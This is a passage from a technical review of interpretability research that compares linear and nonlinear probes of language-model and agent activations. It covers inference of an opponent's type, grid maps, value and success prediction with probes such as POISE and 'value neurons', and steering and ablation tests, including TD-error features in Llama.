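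The study's most useful control is a linear predictor that takes the moves, payoffs and stated strategies as input instead of activations. It predicted the opponent's strategy (the probability of each move) almost as well as the probe of Llama did. This makes sense because the share of As so far is already a good estimate of that strategy. The control predicted the opponent's type only at chance, while the probe did well above chance.

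A linear predictor has to fail at identifying the type if the game draws both types' strategies in the same way. A high share of As points to type 1 in some games and to type 2 in others, depending on which strategy favours A, so no single number in the prompt is correlated with the answer. The network must have combined the moves with the stated strategies before the linear probe read the result. The same argument applies to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If one player's payoffs are a and b in the first row of a zero-sum game and c and d in the second, the other player's probability of choosing the first column in a mixed equilibrium is

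q = (d − b) ÷ (a − b − c + d).

This requires a division, as the regression weights did, and here too the probe of Llama beat a linear predictor that was at chance.

The researchers then made the type harder to infer. In the one-step version, the prompt states each type's strategy. In the two-step version, each type has one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, and the model has to work out the equilibrium strategies. For the larger models, linear probes identified the type in more than 75% of one-step games but fewer than 65% of two-step games. In three-step games, accuracy fell further or levelled off, in some cases near chance.

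The performance of a probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way, again with the largest drop between one step and two. If the models had inferred the type but stored it in a nonlinear form, this probe's performance should have declined less. The result makes it more likely that the models failed to infer the type, although a nonlinear probe can also fail because it has too little data.

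The versions differ in the number of steps and in how much the moves in their example prompts reveal. The last column below gives the accuracy of an ideal observer after eight rounds, with four of each colour in the two-step case.

| Version | Type 1 plays A | Type 2 plays A | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.28 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Two steps | 0.82 (red), 0.50 (blue) | 0.05 (red), 0.80 (blue) | Over 98% |
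| Three steps | 0.51 | 0.70 | 72% |

If these examples are typical, lack of evidence cannot explain the drop from one step to two, because the two-step games are the easiest for an ideal observer. Two models that could reason in writing first, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type more often with two steps than with one. But some of the poor performance with three steps may come from types that play too similarly to tell apart. Reporting each probe's score relative to the ideal observer's would show how much of the poor performance comes from this similarity.

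Sobotka and colleagues also measured description length for the one-step games. In early layers, the activations saved no bits compared with sending the labels directly. In later layers, they shortened the code by a factor of up to 1.85 for Llama (layer 40), 1.82 for Qwen (layer 50) and 1.20 for gpt-oss (layer 20). This supports the one-step result, but they did not repeat the measurement for two or three steps, so it does not test the decline. The measurement used 15 rounds from each of 500 games. If rounds from the same game fell into different blocks, a probe could identify the game from an earlier block and reuse its label, which would overstate the compression.

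Another result may depend more on using a linear probe. Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in the decoded log-odds after each round with the exact change. In the example above, an A should add 0.81 whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. The decoded changes were about the right size in early rounds but became too small later. By round 10, their correlation with the exact changes was less than half its initial value. The researchers conclude that the models' belief updates drift away from Bayes' rule.

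A linear probe could produce this pattern even if the model had everything it needed. After t rounds in which a share f of the opponent's moves were A, the log-odds in the example are

t(1.48f − 0.67).

Attention computes weighted averages, so a transformer may well store the share f and the round number t instead of two counts. A single linear probe used for all rounds could read f but could not multiply it by t. Each new move also changes f by less than the one before, so the decoded changes would shrink. For example, a second A in three rounds raises f from 0.50 to 0.67, but a sixth A in eleven rounds raises it only from 0.50 to 0.55. Multiplying by t never changes which type is more likely, so comparing the accuracy of linear and nonlinear probes would not detect the problem, though comparing the size of their updates might. The models' own stated probabilities also became less consistent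 with Bayes' rule over time, which supports Sobotka and colleagues' explanation without relying on a probe.

### A map that the linear probe could not query

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the largest gap between linear and nonlinear probes in this group of studies. The study gave GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells and asked it to move towards a goal. Probes at layers 7, 15 and 23 classified each cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Most of the results use layer 15 at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason.

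An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The researchers suggest that the model encodes the environment nonlinearly.

The design of the probe offers a simpler explanation. One probe handles every cell, and its input is the activation h followed by the cell's coordinates x and y. The linear probe's score for "goal" is therefore

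w·h + ux + vy + c.

The difference between this score at two cells depends only on their coordinates, because w·h is the same for both. With two labels, "goal" and "not goal", the probe would rank the cells in the same order in every grid, wherever the goal was. With five labels, the boundaries between them can shift, but the probe still has no direct way to compare the goal's position with the cell's.

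Suppose a corridor has two cells, at x = −1 and x = 1, and the activation holds the goal's position g exactly, as −1 or 1. Then gx is 1 if the cell at x contains the goal and −1 if it doesn't. This is the product ab from the first section, which an MLP can learn. A linear probe can do no better than chance, even though g is perfectly linear in the activation.

The 36.6-point gap is thus poor evidence of a nonlinear map. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, as the Othello studies did for each square, or use linear probes to predict the goal's row and column. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activation by a learned vector for each cell, would also work and is still linear in the activation. If these probes also did badly, the evidence for a nonlinear map would be much stronger.

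One comparison in the same study does not have this problem, because its probes did not have to answer a question about a particular cell. The researchers probed for the length of the shortest path to the goal, which is closely related to a state's value, since a shorter path means a sooner reward.

| Probe | Stage | Average error (steps) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
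| MLP | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| MLP | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |

Neither probe was clearly better, since the MLP had the smaller average error but the linear probe had the higher R², which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Both scores should be compared with a baseline that uses only grid size, because paths are longer in larger grids. In open grids with the agent and goal placed at random, size alone would explain at least a fifth of the variance if the probes covered all five sizes together.

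The researchers also trained small transformers as probes to predict the agent's next ten moves. A two-layer probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, while accuracy for the map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers argue that the probes were not solving the maze themselves, because a four-layer probe did not consistently beat a two-layer one. But overfitting could also explain this result, since there were only 3,000 training examples.

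### What separates the successes from the failures

In these studies, no nonlinear probe recovered a hidden task that a suitable linear probe had clearly missed. Both kinds of probe predicted the distance to the goal about equally well, and both got worse at predicting the opponent's type as the inference became harder. The nonlinear probe did much better on the map, but that task required multiplying the activation by a separate input, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes failed on the Othello colours for a similar reason, since each colour was the product of the disc's owner and whose turn it was.

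There is also reason to expect linear probes to work for beliefs that affect the output. As with the chance of winning at poker, the best prediction of the next token is an average of each task's prediction, weighted by the belief in that task. A network that has the separate predictions needs those weights before its output, and it is useful to have them in a form that is easy to read. But the network may hold log-odds instead of probabilities. A probe with a softmax, as in MetaOthello, works best if the log-odds are linear in the activations, while Shai and colleagues' regression works best if the probabilities are. If one of them scores low, it may be worth trying the other before an MLP.

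If a belief no longer affects a model's output, there may be little for any probe to detect. MetaOthello includes another variant, DelFlank, in which players can move next to any of their own discs and remove trapped discs from the board. DelFlank allows many more moves than standard Othello, and out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in both games at move 10. So on longer sequences that are legal in both, the best strategy is to predict as if the game were standard Othello.

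A transformer trained on both games appears to do this. On such sequences, a linear probe at layer 5 recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The DelFlank probe was highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, so the most likely reason for the drop is that the model had stopped tracking a board it almost never needs.

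## Language models: predicting their own success

When someone can check a language model's answers, each question has a value for that model, which is the probability that the model will answer it correctly. This probability is not in the question's text and differs between models. Two studies found information about it in activations. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, fitted a linear probe to thousands of inputs, and it did about as well as much larger nonlinear probes. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a nonlinear probe and concluded that the probe needs fewer than 1% of an activation's coordinates.

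### The value of a question or a partial answer

Let x be the prompt, y an answer sampled from the model, and R(x,y) a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The value of the prompt is the expected reward:

V(x) = E[R(x,y)] = Pr(correct | x).

The only reward comes at the end, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish correctly from that point. Suppose a model picks one of two methods at random, and only the first works. The value is 0.5 at the prompt and becomes 1 or 0 once the model picks a method, so the temporal-difference error at that step is +0.5 or −0.5.

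Researchers can't calculate V(x) directly for a large model, but they can estimate it by sampling K answers and taking the share that are correct. The standard error of this estimate is √(V(1 − V)/K), which is 0.18 for eight answers to a question with V = 0.5. This noise limits the score of any probe. If the true values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a probe that predicted them all exactly would have a correlation of only 0.89 and a mean absolute error of 0.11 when compared with eight-answer averages. Its AUC for predicting whether a single attempt succeeds would be 0.83. The best possible scores improve if, on most questions, the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

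Training a probe does not require repeated sampling. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) labels every partial answer with the result of the finished one and trains an MLP probe on these labels with cross-entropy. Each label is 0 or 1, but the loss is lowest when the probe outputs the probability of success, so the probe recovers the value function as long as some setting of its weights can express it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds that the best possible probe outputs the average value of all partial answers that share the same activations. This average equals the value of a particular partial answer only if the activations keep all the information in the text that is relevant to the outcome.

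### Earlier probes for correctness and difficulty

According to Xu and colleagues, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) proposed a "value head", an extra output that predicts whether a model can answer a question correctly. Later, Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness with linear probes of activations from the question alone, and Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a two-layer MLP on activations to estimate how difficult a question is for a model. Choi and colleagues report that researchers mainly used such probes for diagnosis or to control a model while it answers, for example by stopping it early. *Right Makes Might* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues (not the group that studied regression) with a linear probe that predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

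Nonlinear probes have improved little on linear ones in most of this work. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) looks for signs of made-up answers in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. Its MLP probes rarely did much better than linear ones and sometimes did far worse when examples were scarce, probably because they overfitted.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an exception. Its probes read activations from before the model starts to answer. Linear and MLP probes were about equally good at predicting how difficult people find a question, and MLPs were little or no better at predicting the model's own success under ordinary decoding. But when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at high effort, an MLP reached an AUC of 0.76 in predicting whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe.

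The paper suggests that reasoning changes the representation so that the signal remains only in nonlinear form. However, the probes read activations from before the reasoning begins, so longer reasoning changes the target much more than the probe's input. A simpler explanation is that success after long reasoning depends on the question in a more complicated way, which an MLP can partly learn. The MLPs' advantage also depended on the target, since high effort hurt them more than the linear probes when the probes had to predict the success rate.

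### A linear probe in place of a critic

Choi and colleagues wanted value estimates for reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions and each update makes its successful answers more likely. Subtracting a baseline from each reward makes the updates less noisy, and V(x) is close to the best baseline. For a question with V = 0.9, a correct answer counts as +0.1 and a wrong one as −0.9. One standard algorithm, PPO, estimates the value with a critic, a second network about as large as the model. Another, GRPO, averages the rewards of a group of answers to the same question, so each update can include fewer different questions.

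Their own algorithm, POISE, estimates the value with a probe. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs.

| Input | Count |
|---|---|
| Layer-19 activation, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt | 2,560 |
| Layer-19 activation, averaged over the last ten tokens of the reasoning | 2,560 |
| Average entropy of the next-token predictions over the whole response, the reasoning and the final answer | 3 |

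Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. The probe is a ridge regression on standardised inputs, with predictions limited to the range 0 to 1.

For training, they sampled K answers to each question and gave answer i the target

V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (number of correct answers among the others) ÷ (K − 1).

If three of eight answers are correct, the target is 2/7 for each correct answer and 3/7 for each wrong one, because the target excludes the reward of the answer that the probe reads. Choi and colleagues argue that the probe therefore learns to predict the value of the question instead of checking the answer. This is only partly right, because a correct answer is evidence that the question is easy, so checking the answer still helps to predict the target. If true values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a probe that detected only whether the answer it read was correct would have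 a correlation of 0.52 with the average reward of eight other answers, or 0.65 if the eight included the answer it read.

They compared the probe with a critic on four models and five datasets, covering maths, coding, tool use and following instructions. The critic was a copy of the model with a new output. They trained all of its weights, except on the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, where they trained only a small add-on. The probe and the critic each had 4,096 training examples. On held-out questions, the probe had a lower absolute error than the critic in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and a higher correlation in 18. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

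| Dataset | Critic: error | Probe: error | Critic: r | Probe: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 0.262 | 0.141 | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 0.393 | 0.231 | 0.384 | 0.609 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.499 | 0.234 | 0.056 | 0.612 |
| ToolDial (tool use) | 0.303 | 0.188 | 0.440 | 0.840 |
| IF-RLVR (instructions) | 0.350 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.642 |

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, as Choi and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the critic sees only the question while the probe also sees a finished attempt. In a separate test on maths questions, a probe of the prompt's activations alone had a lower correlation than the critic had on DAPO-Math (0.569 against 0.676), but also a lower error (0.234 against 0.262). Most of the probe's advantage in correlation therefore seems to come from the attempt. The question and the model's weights together fix the probability of success,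 so the question is enough in principle, but calculating that probability means working out what the model would do, and an attempt is one run of that calculation.

Some of the critics also barely learned anything. On AceCoder, the critic's error was 0.499, while always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. A network with billions of weights may need more than 4,096 examples.

In reinforcement learning, a baseline predicted from a finished answer can cancel that answer's reward. An accurate probe would predict nearly 1 for correct answers and nearly 0 for wrong ones, so subtracting its prediction from the reward would leave little to learn from. POISE therefore samples two answers to each question and computes each answer's baseline from the other. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 50.1% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when each answer supplied its own baseline.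 A version that used only the prompt's activations reached 47.5%, and PPO with a critic reached 49.3%.

POISE refits its probe at every training step, and its main experiments use separate probes for maths, code and everything else. The value stayed about equally easy to predict as the model changed, but this does not show that the same direction in the activations encoded it throughout, or that one direction would work for every subject.

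### Why the nonlinear probes did no better

On maths questions with Qwen3-4B, Choi and colleagues compared the linear probe with seven MLPs that had the same inputs.

| Probe | Absolute error | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (ridge) | 0.124 | 0.834 |
| MLP, 1 × 512 | 0.154 | 0.778 |
| MLP, 3 × 512 | 0.123 | 0.780 |
| MLP, 5 × 512 | 0.128 | 0.765 |
| MLP, 7 × 512 | 0.124 | 0.763 |
| MLP, 9 × 512 | 0.133 | 0.814 |
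| MLP, 3 × 1,024 | 0.117 | 0.801 |
| MLP, 5 × 1,024 | 0.128 | 0.754 |

The names give the number of layers and their width. No MLP matched the linear probe's correlation, though two had a slightly lower absolute error.

A shortage of data is the most likely reason. The smallest MLP has about 2.6 million weights, or about 640 per example if this comparison used 4,096 examples, like the one with the critics. In the Connect Four study, Chen and colleagues had about two training positions per weight, and their nonlinear probe did far better than the linear one. The MLP scores also show no clear pattern (nine layers did better than seven), which suggests that they depend partly on how well each training run went.

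The lower absolute errors do not necessarily mean that those two MLPs estimated the value better. Suppose the probe cannot distinguish between the questions in a group, and the model always answers 80% of them correctly and always fails on the rest. Predicting the average, 0.8, for every question gives a mean squared error of 0.16 and a mean absolute error of 0.32. Predicting 1 instead raises the squared error to 0.20 but lowers the absolute error to 0.20. A probe that pushes its predictions towards 0 and 1 can therefore have a lower absolute error but estimate the average, which is the quantity used as a baseline, less accurately.

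The linear probe also had help from its inputs. Choi and colleagues tested each kind of input separately.

| Input | Absolute error | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.251 | 0.494 |
| Prompt activations | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Reasoning activations | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Both activations and entropy | 0.124 | 0.834 |

Entropy alone raised the correlation to 0.780. The entropy at one token is −Σ p log p, where the probabilities p come from applying the output map and a softmax to the last activation. This nonlinear function of the activation is then averaged over a response that can be thousands of tokens long. The full probe is linear in its 5,123 inputs, but it isn't a linear probe of the model's activations in the sense this report has used so far.

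The entropy inputs also make the correlation vary less across layers. Among the 18 layers tested, it ranged only from 0.807 at layer 1 to 0.834 at layer 19. The entropy inputs are the same at every layer and achieve a correlation of 0.780 by themselves. Adding the activations raises this by 0.027 at layer 1 and by twice as much, 0.054, at layer 19. With the activations alone, the correlation might well rise more steeply across layers.

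Early layers may also do well because the probe is applied to the end of a finished piece of reasoning. The last ten tokens might come from a confident conclusion or from an attempt that ran out of space. A layer-1 activation still contains much of the information about which token it came from, so an average over ten tokens resembles a list of the words used. A linear probe trained only on counts of those words would show how much of the score comes from the text itself.

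Averaging over tokens is a linear operation, so it doesn't make the probe nonlinear. It can cancel out details that vary from token to token and leave what the ten tokens share, which can make a signal easier to find with few examples. But it also hides the order of the tokens and which of them carried the information.

The best evidence for linear readability in this study is the correlation of 0.821 from the reasoning activations, obtained without the entropy inputs. By the end of an attempt, a weighted sum of Qwen's activations predicts the question's value well. However, the probe could be adding up clues that the model never combines, such as the topic, signs of hesitation and whether the reasoning reached an answer, as with the sum 2a + 3b in the first section. The MLP results don't rule out a nonlinear code either, since an MLP might outperform the linear probe if trained on more than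 4,096 examples.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues asked where in an activation the information is. They used temporal-difference learning to train a two-layer MLP with 1,024 hidden units on the activation of every token in a model's answers. Because the only reward comes at the end and the discount factor is 0.99999, the target is almost exactly the probability of success. They then evaluated the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

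They describe the probe as deliberately simple, so that its predictions reflect the activations rather than features the probe learned itself. But it has about 3.7 million weights for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 3,584 numbers per activation. MATH500, one of their main datasets, has 500 problems. The model answered each problem once and 80% of the problems were used for training, so the probe was trained on only 400 outcomes. All the tokens in an answer share its outcome, so they don't provide independent labels.

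To find the important coordinates, Xu and colleagues ranked each one by the total size of the weights connecting it to the probe's hidden layer, then removed the lowest-ranked ones without retraining. The AUC stayed about the same or rose slightly when only 1% of the coordinates remained. They call these coordinates "value neurons".

Before generation, the value neurons predicted success modestly, with an AUC of 0.67 averaged over four models and two datasets. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it beat the value neurons on both datasets (0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500). Xu and colleagues also picked the share of coordinates that gave the best AUC, which tends to inflate the result. With about 100 test problems, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage over question length is small by comparison for any single model. At the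 last token of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding that activations from the reasoning are much more informative than those from the prompt.

A linear probe of the full activation, based on Cencerrado and colleagues' method, averaged 0.60. The two probes also differed in their training objective and in the number of coordinates they used, so the difference of 0.07 cannot be attributed to nonlinearity alone.

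The stable AUC shows that this probe relies mainly on a few coordinates. It doesn't show that the information is confined to them, since a probe retrained on the other 99% of coordinates might do as well. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Under the symmetry that Lee and Kondor use, a rotation of the residual stream could spread the same information over every coordinate without changing the model's output.

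The selected coordinates recur across datasets and between related models. When the researchers kept 1% of the coordinates in layer 3 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sets for school maths (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC) shared at least three-quarters of their members. A 7-billion-parameter base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning shared about 44%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This overlap would be expected if a model kept its value estimate in fixed places, but also if the probe favoured coordinates that are unusually large or important for general reasons.

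Xu and colleagues looked for a second group, "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They trained another small MLP to predict the temporal-difference error for each paragraph of an answer, using errors estimated by Monte Carlo sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the predicted and estimated errors, averaged across layers, was 0.281 with the best of four thresholds for excluding small errors and 0.152 with the lowest threshold. These correlations are weak evidence that the coordinates encode the error.

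The predictions were still useful. The researchers had models write four versions of each paragraph and keep the one that the dopamine probe rated highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for picking a version at random and 67.3% for the best alternative, which used the model's own estimate of whether a version was correct. The probe's ratings therefore reflect something about a paragraph's quality, whether or not any coordinate is devoted to it.

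### Does damage to reasoning show that the coordinates encode value?

To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed (%) | Random 1% zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
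| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 |

In the random control, removing 1% of the coordinates usually does little harm. But most coordinates may be unimportant for this purpose, so a better control is to remove other coordinates that are likely to matter. Xu and colleagues did this in layer 2 with four kinds of coordinates that earlier research had singled out.

| Zeroed in layer 2 | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | ARC (%) |
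|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Massive activations (a few extremely large values) | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| Super weights (single weights with outsized effects) | 74.6 | 91.2 | 80.4 |
| Rogue dimensions (coordinates that dominate similarity scores) | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Attention sinks (tokens that attract attention whatever their content) | 73.2 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

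Zeroing the value neurons did the most damage on all three datasets, even though the probe that selected them was trained only on maths problems. These results make it unlikely that any one of the four known peculiarities alone explains the damage in layer 2. However, zeroing the value neurons harmed performance on MATH500 least in layer 2. The controls provide less evidence about layer 5, where the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems.

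Xu and colleagues conclude that the interventions confirm that value neurons are "specifically tied to reward signals". They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they call the intervention results preliminary and name two possible confounds. The probe may be unstable, since training it on a different sample of answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates may have large activations. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that they say improved their understanding of the results.

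Zeroing a large activation can disturb all the others, because Qwen models divide the activation vector by its root-mean-square size before passing it to each component. Suppose one of 3,584 coordinates equals 100 and all the others have a size of about 1. Zeroing that coordinate reduces the root mean square from about 1.9 to 1.0, which makes every other coordinate almost twice as large after the division. The model could fail because of this change in scale, even if the zeroed coordinate carried no information about the question.

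*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) similarly distinguishes the information lost by zeroing a neuron from the noise that zeroing can add by pushing the activation outside its usual range. For example, if an activation usually lies between 49 and 51, replacing it with its average of 50 removes all the information in its variation and moves it by at most 1. Setting it to zero removes the same information but moves it by about 50. If accuracy fell sharply after zeroing but hardly at all after substituting the average, the drop would be due to the shift rather than the lost information.

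Even if the damage did come from lost information, it would not show which information was lost. A model's accuracy would fall if it lost anything it needs to solve a maths problem, such as the numbers in the question or the operation to perform next. A probe could select coordinates that hold such things because they also help to predict success, as the length of the question does.

There is also no obvious reason why losing an estimate of success should stop a model from doing arithmetic. A model without one might spend too long on a hopeless approach or express too much confidence, but it should still solve easy problems. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown. The same doubt applies to the reported link between value neurons and dopamine neurons. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons changed the pattern of peaks in one dopamine neuron, while zeroing a random 20% did not,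 but almost any severe disruption of earlier layers could change a later neuron's activity.

A more specific test would change the supposed estimate without destroying it. If these coordinates hold the model's estimate of its chance of success, swapping their values between an easy question and a hard one should change the model's stated confidence, or how soon it abandons an approach, without impairing its ability to do the calculations.

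## Changing the activations: does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read a quantity perfectly even if the network's output does not depend on it. To test whether the network uses the quantity, researchers change the activation and let the rest of the network run. If the output changes as it should when the quantity changes, the network probably uses it. Any other change is weaker evidence because general damage to the network could explain it, as it could when value neurons are zeroed.

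### Adding, removing and swapping

The most common intervention, often called steering, adds a probe's direction to the activation. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, give a formula for a linear probe with weights w:

h′ = h + (t′ − t)w ÷ ‖w‖²,

where t is the target's current value, t′ is the value the researcher wants, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This raises the probe's reading by exactly t′ − t. For example, the probe 2a + 3b reads 5 when a and b are both 1. To raise the reading to 18, the formula adds 13 × (2, 3) ÷ 13 = (2, 3), and at a = 3, b = 4 the probe does read 18.

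Researchers can also remove a direction:

h′ = h − (w·h)w ÷ ‖w‖².

Zeroing one coordinate is the special case where w has a single nonzero weight. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) treats adding a direction as a test of sufficiency and removing it as a test of necessity. The two tests can give different results if a network stores several copies of a quantity, because a large addition along one copy's direction may change the network's behaviour even though removing that copy has no effect.

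In a swap, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. This needs no probe, and the network itself produces the copied values. But a swap transfers everything that differs between the inputs, so if it works, something other than the probed quantity may have caused the effect. Swapping only the part along w is more specific, and is the same as applying the steering formula with t′ set to the probe's output on the other input.

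A linear probe gives a single direction, w, for every activation, but with a nonlinear probe the direction depends on the activation. For example, the product ab rises fastest along (1, 1) from the point (1, 1), but along (−1, −1) from (−1, −1), so adding a small positive multiple of (1, 1) raises the product at the first point and lowers it at the second. Researchers have to follow the probe's gradient in small steps and recalculate it as they go, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. If the probe is flexible, these steps may change its output because of quirks of the probe, without changing anything the network uses.

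### What a null result can mean

Steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the network uses the quantity. Suppose coordinate *a* holds the quantity with some noise, coordinate *b* holds it exactly, and later layers read only *a*. The best linear probe puts all its weight on *b*, so steering along its direction has no effect. Real models seem to have this problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions with a large effect on later activations. The restricted probes detected concepts about as well as unrestricted ones, but steering with them worked much better, particularly in early and middle layers.

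The steering dose may also be too small, or the behaviour may already be at its minimum or maximum. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model answered none of 1,000 questions truthfully at any steering dose. But the largest dose was only 8.6% of the typical activation's length, and the model also answered none truthfully without steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

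Bhardwaj and colleagues' null result has more than one possible explanation. They studied π₀.₅, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and probed for the share of the task still to be done, which is closely related to a state's value. A linear probe at layer 0 reached an R² of 0.95. They then used the formula to add the equivalent of 20% more progress to the activations at that layer. Probes at the 17 later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

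The researchers conclude that progress is readable but not steerable. However, the formula adds the smallest vector that produces the required reading, and that vector may be tiny compared with the activation. The layer-0 probe also gave nearly the same reading when the instruction named a different object, so it probably relied on the images alone. Later layers may compute progress from other features of those images, and the experiment did not test whether changing progress at one of those layers would affect the robot.

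Removing a direction can have an effect even when adding it does not. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering failed to correct a language model's errors on medical questions, but erasing the decodable direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. About 88% of the signal overlapped with computation the model needed for the task anyway.

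Positive results can mislead too. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes an intervention on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Changing its activations along a direction for vertical position raised its accuracy on up-or-down questions from 58.5% to 79%. The gain was just as large when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey image, so the intervention had not helped the model use the picture.

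### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

Demircan and colleagues looked for values and temporal-difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B and then tested whether the model used them. In their first task, Llama chose Left or Right twice. The first choice led to an apple or an orange, and only the second could earn points. A learner that considers only immediate reward has no reason to prefer either first move, so doing well requires looking ahead.

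The larger Llama model played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven episodes, and often found the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices better than a myopic learner did, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). It also predicted them better than a rule that repeats the moves of the best episode so far.

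To search Llama's activations, Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation h from a few active features z:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

h̃ = W₂z + b₂.

Training uses no labels. It minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − h̃‖² plus a penalty on the size of z, which pushes most features to zero. Each feature is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, with negative values set to zero, so it resembles a linear probe whose direction the researcher did not choose. Each feature also has its own column in W₂, which gives the direction for adding it to the activation or removing it.

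Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of Llama's 80 layers for each task. For each target, they picked the feature that correlated with it most strongly. Features that tracked immediate rewards, Q-values and TD errors emerged gradually over the layers. In the first task, the best match for the TD error was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards or the effects of a move. The researchers chose to average the TD errors from the last four moves as the target because this fitted Llama well, so the feature does not isolate the latest error.

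They then replaced the layer-34 activation before each choice with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out this feature. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. Leaving out the feature least correlated with the TD error did not worsen the fit. That control also used a reconstruction, so reconstruction errors cannot explain the worse fit. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 weakened the correlations between later features and both Q-values and TD errors.

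This is good evidence that Llama relies on something the feature carries, but the control may have been too weak. The control feature was unrelated to the TD error and may also have been unrelated to the task. A better control would remove an equally active feature that tracks something else Llama relies on, such as the last reward. Another useful test would be to increase the TD feature after Llama picks Left. If the feature works as a TD error, Llama should then pick Left more often in that state.

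In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid, more accurately with the true rewards than with random ones. Zeroing four features from layer 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, made its predictions significantly worse. Zeroing the least correlated features from the same layers had little effect. Every episode started in the same place, so Llama could have done well by copying earlier routes. In a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, the accuracy of the rule that repeats the best episode fell to about chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. This makes copying a poor explanation of its behaviour, although the zeroing results come from the smaller grid.

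In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk among 15 words arranged in three groups and predicted the next word. TD learning can build a "successor representation" of such a walk, which records how often each word is likely to appear in future, with later visits counting less. SAE features had a correlation of 0.62 with this representation and 0.49 with a table of one-step transition probabilities. For the matching error signals, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.18.

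Zeroing one TD feature in layer 64 lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible score was 25%, because four words could follow each word. Predicting the next word requires only the one-step table, so the drop shows that the feature helped with prediction but doesn't show that Llama relied on the successor representation.

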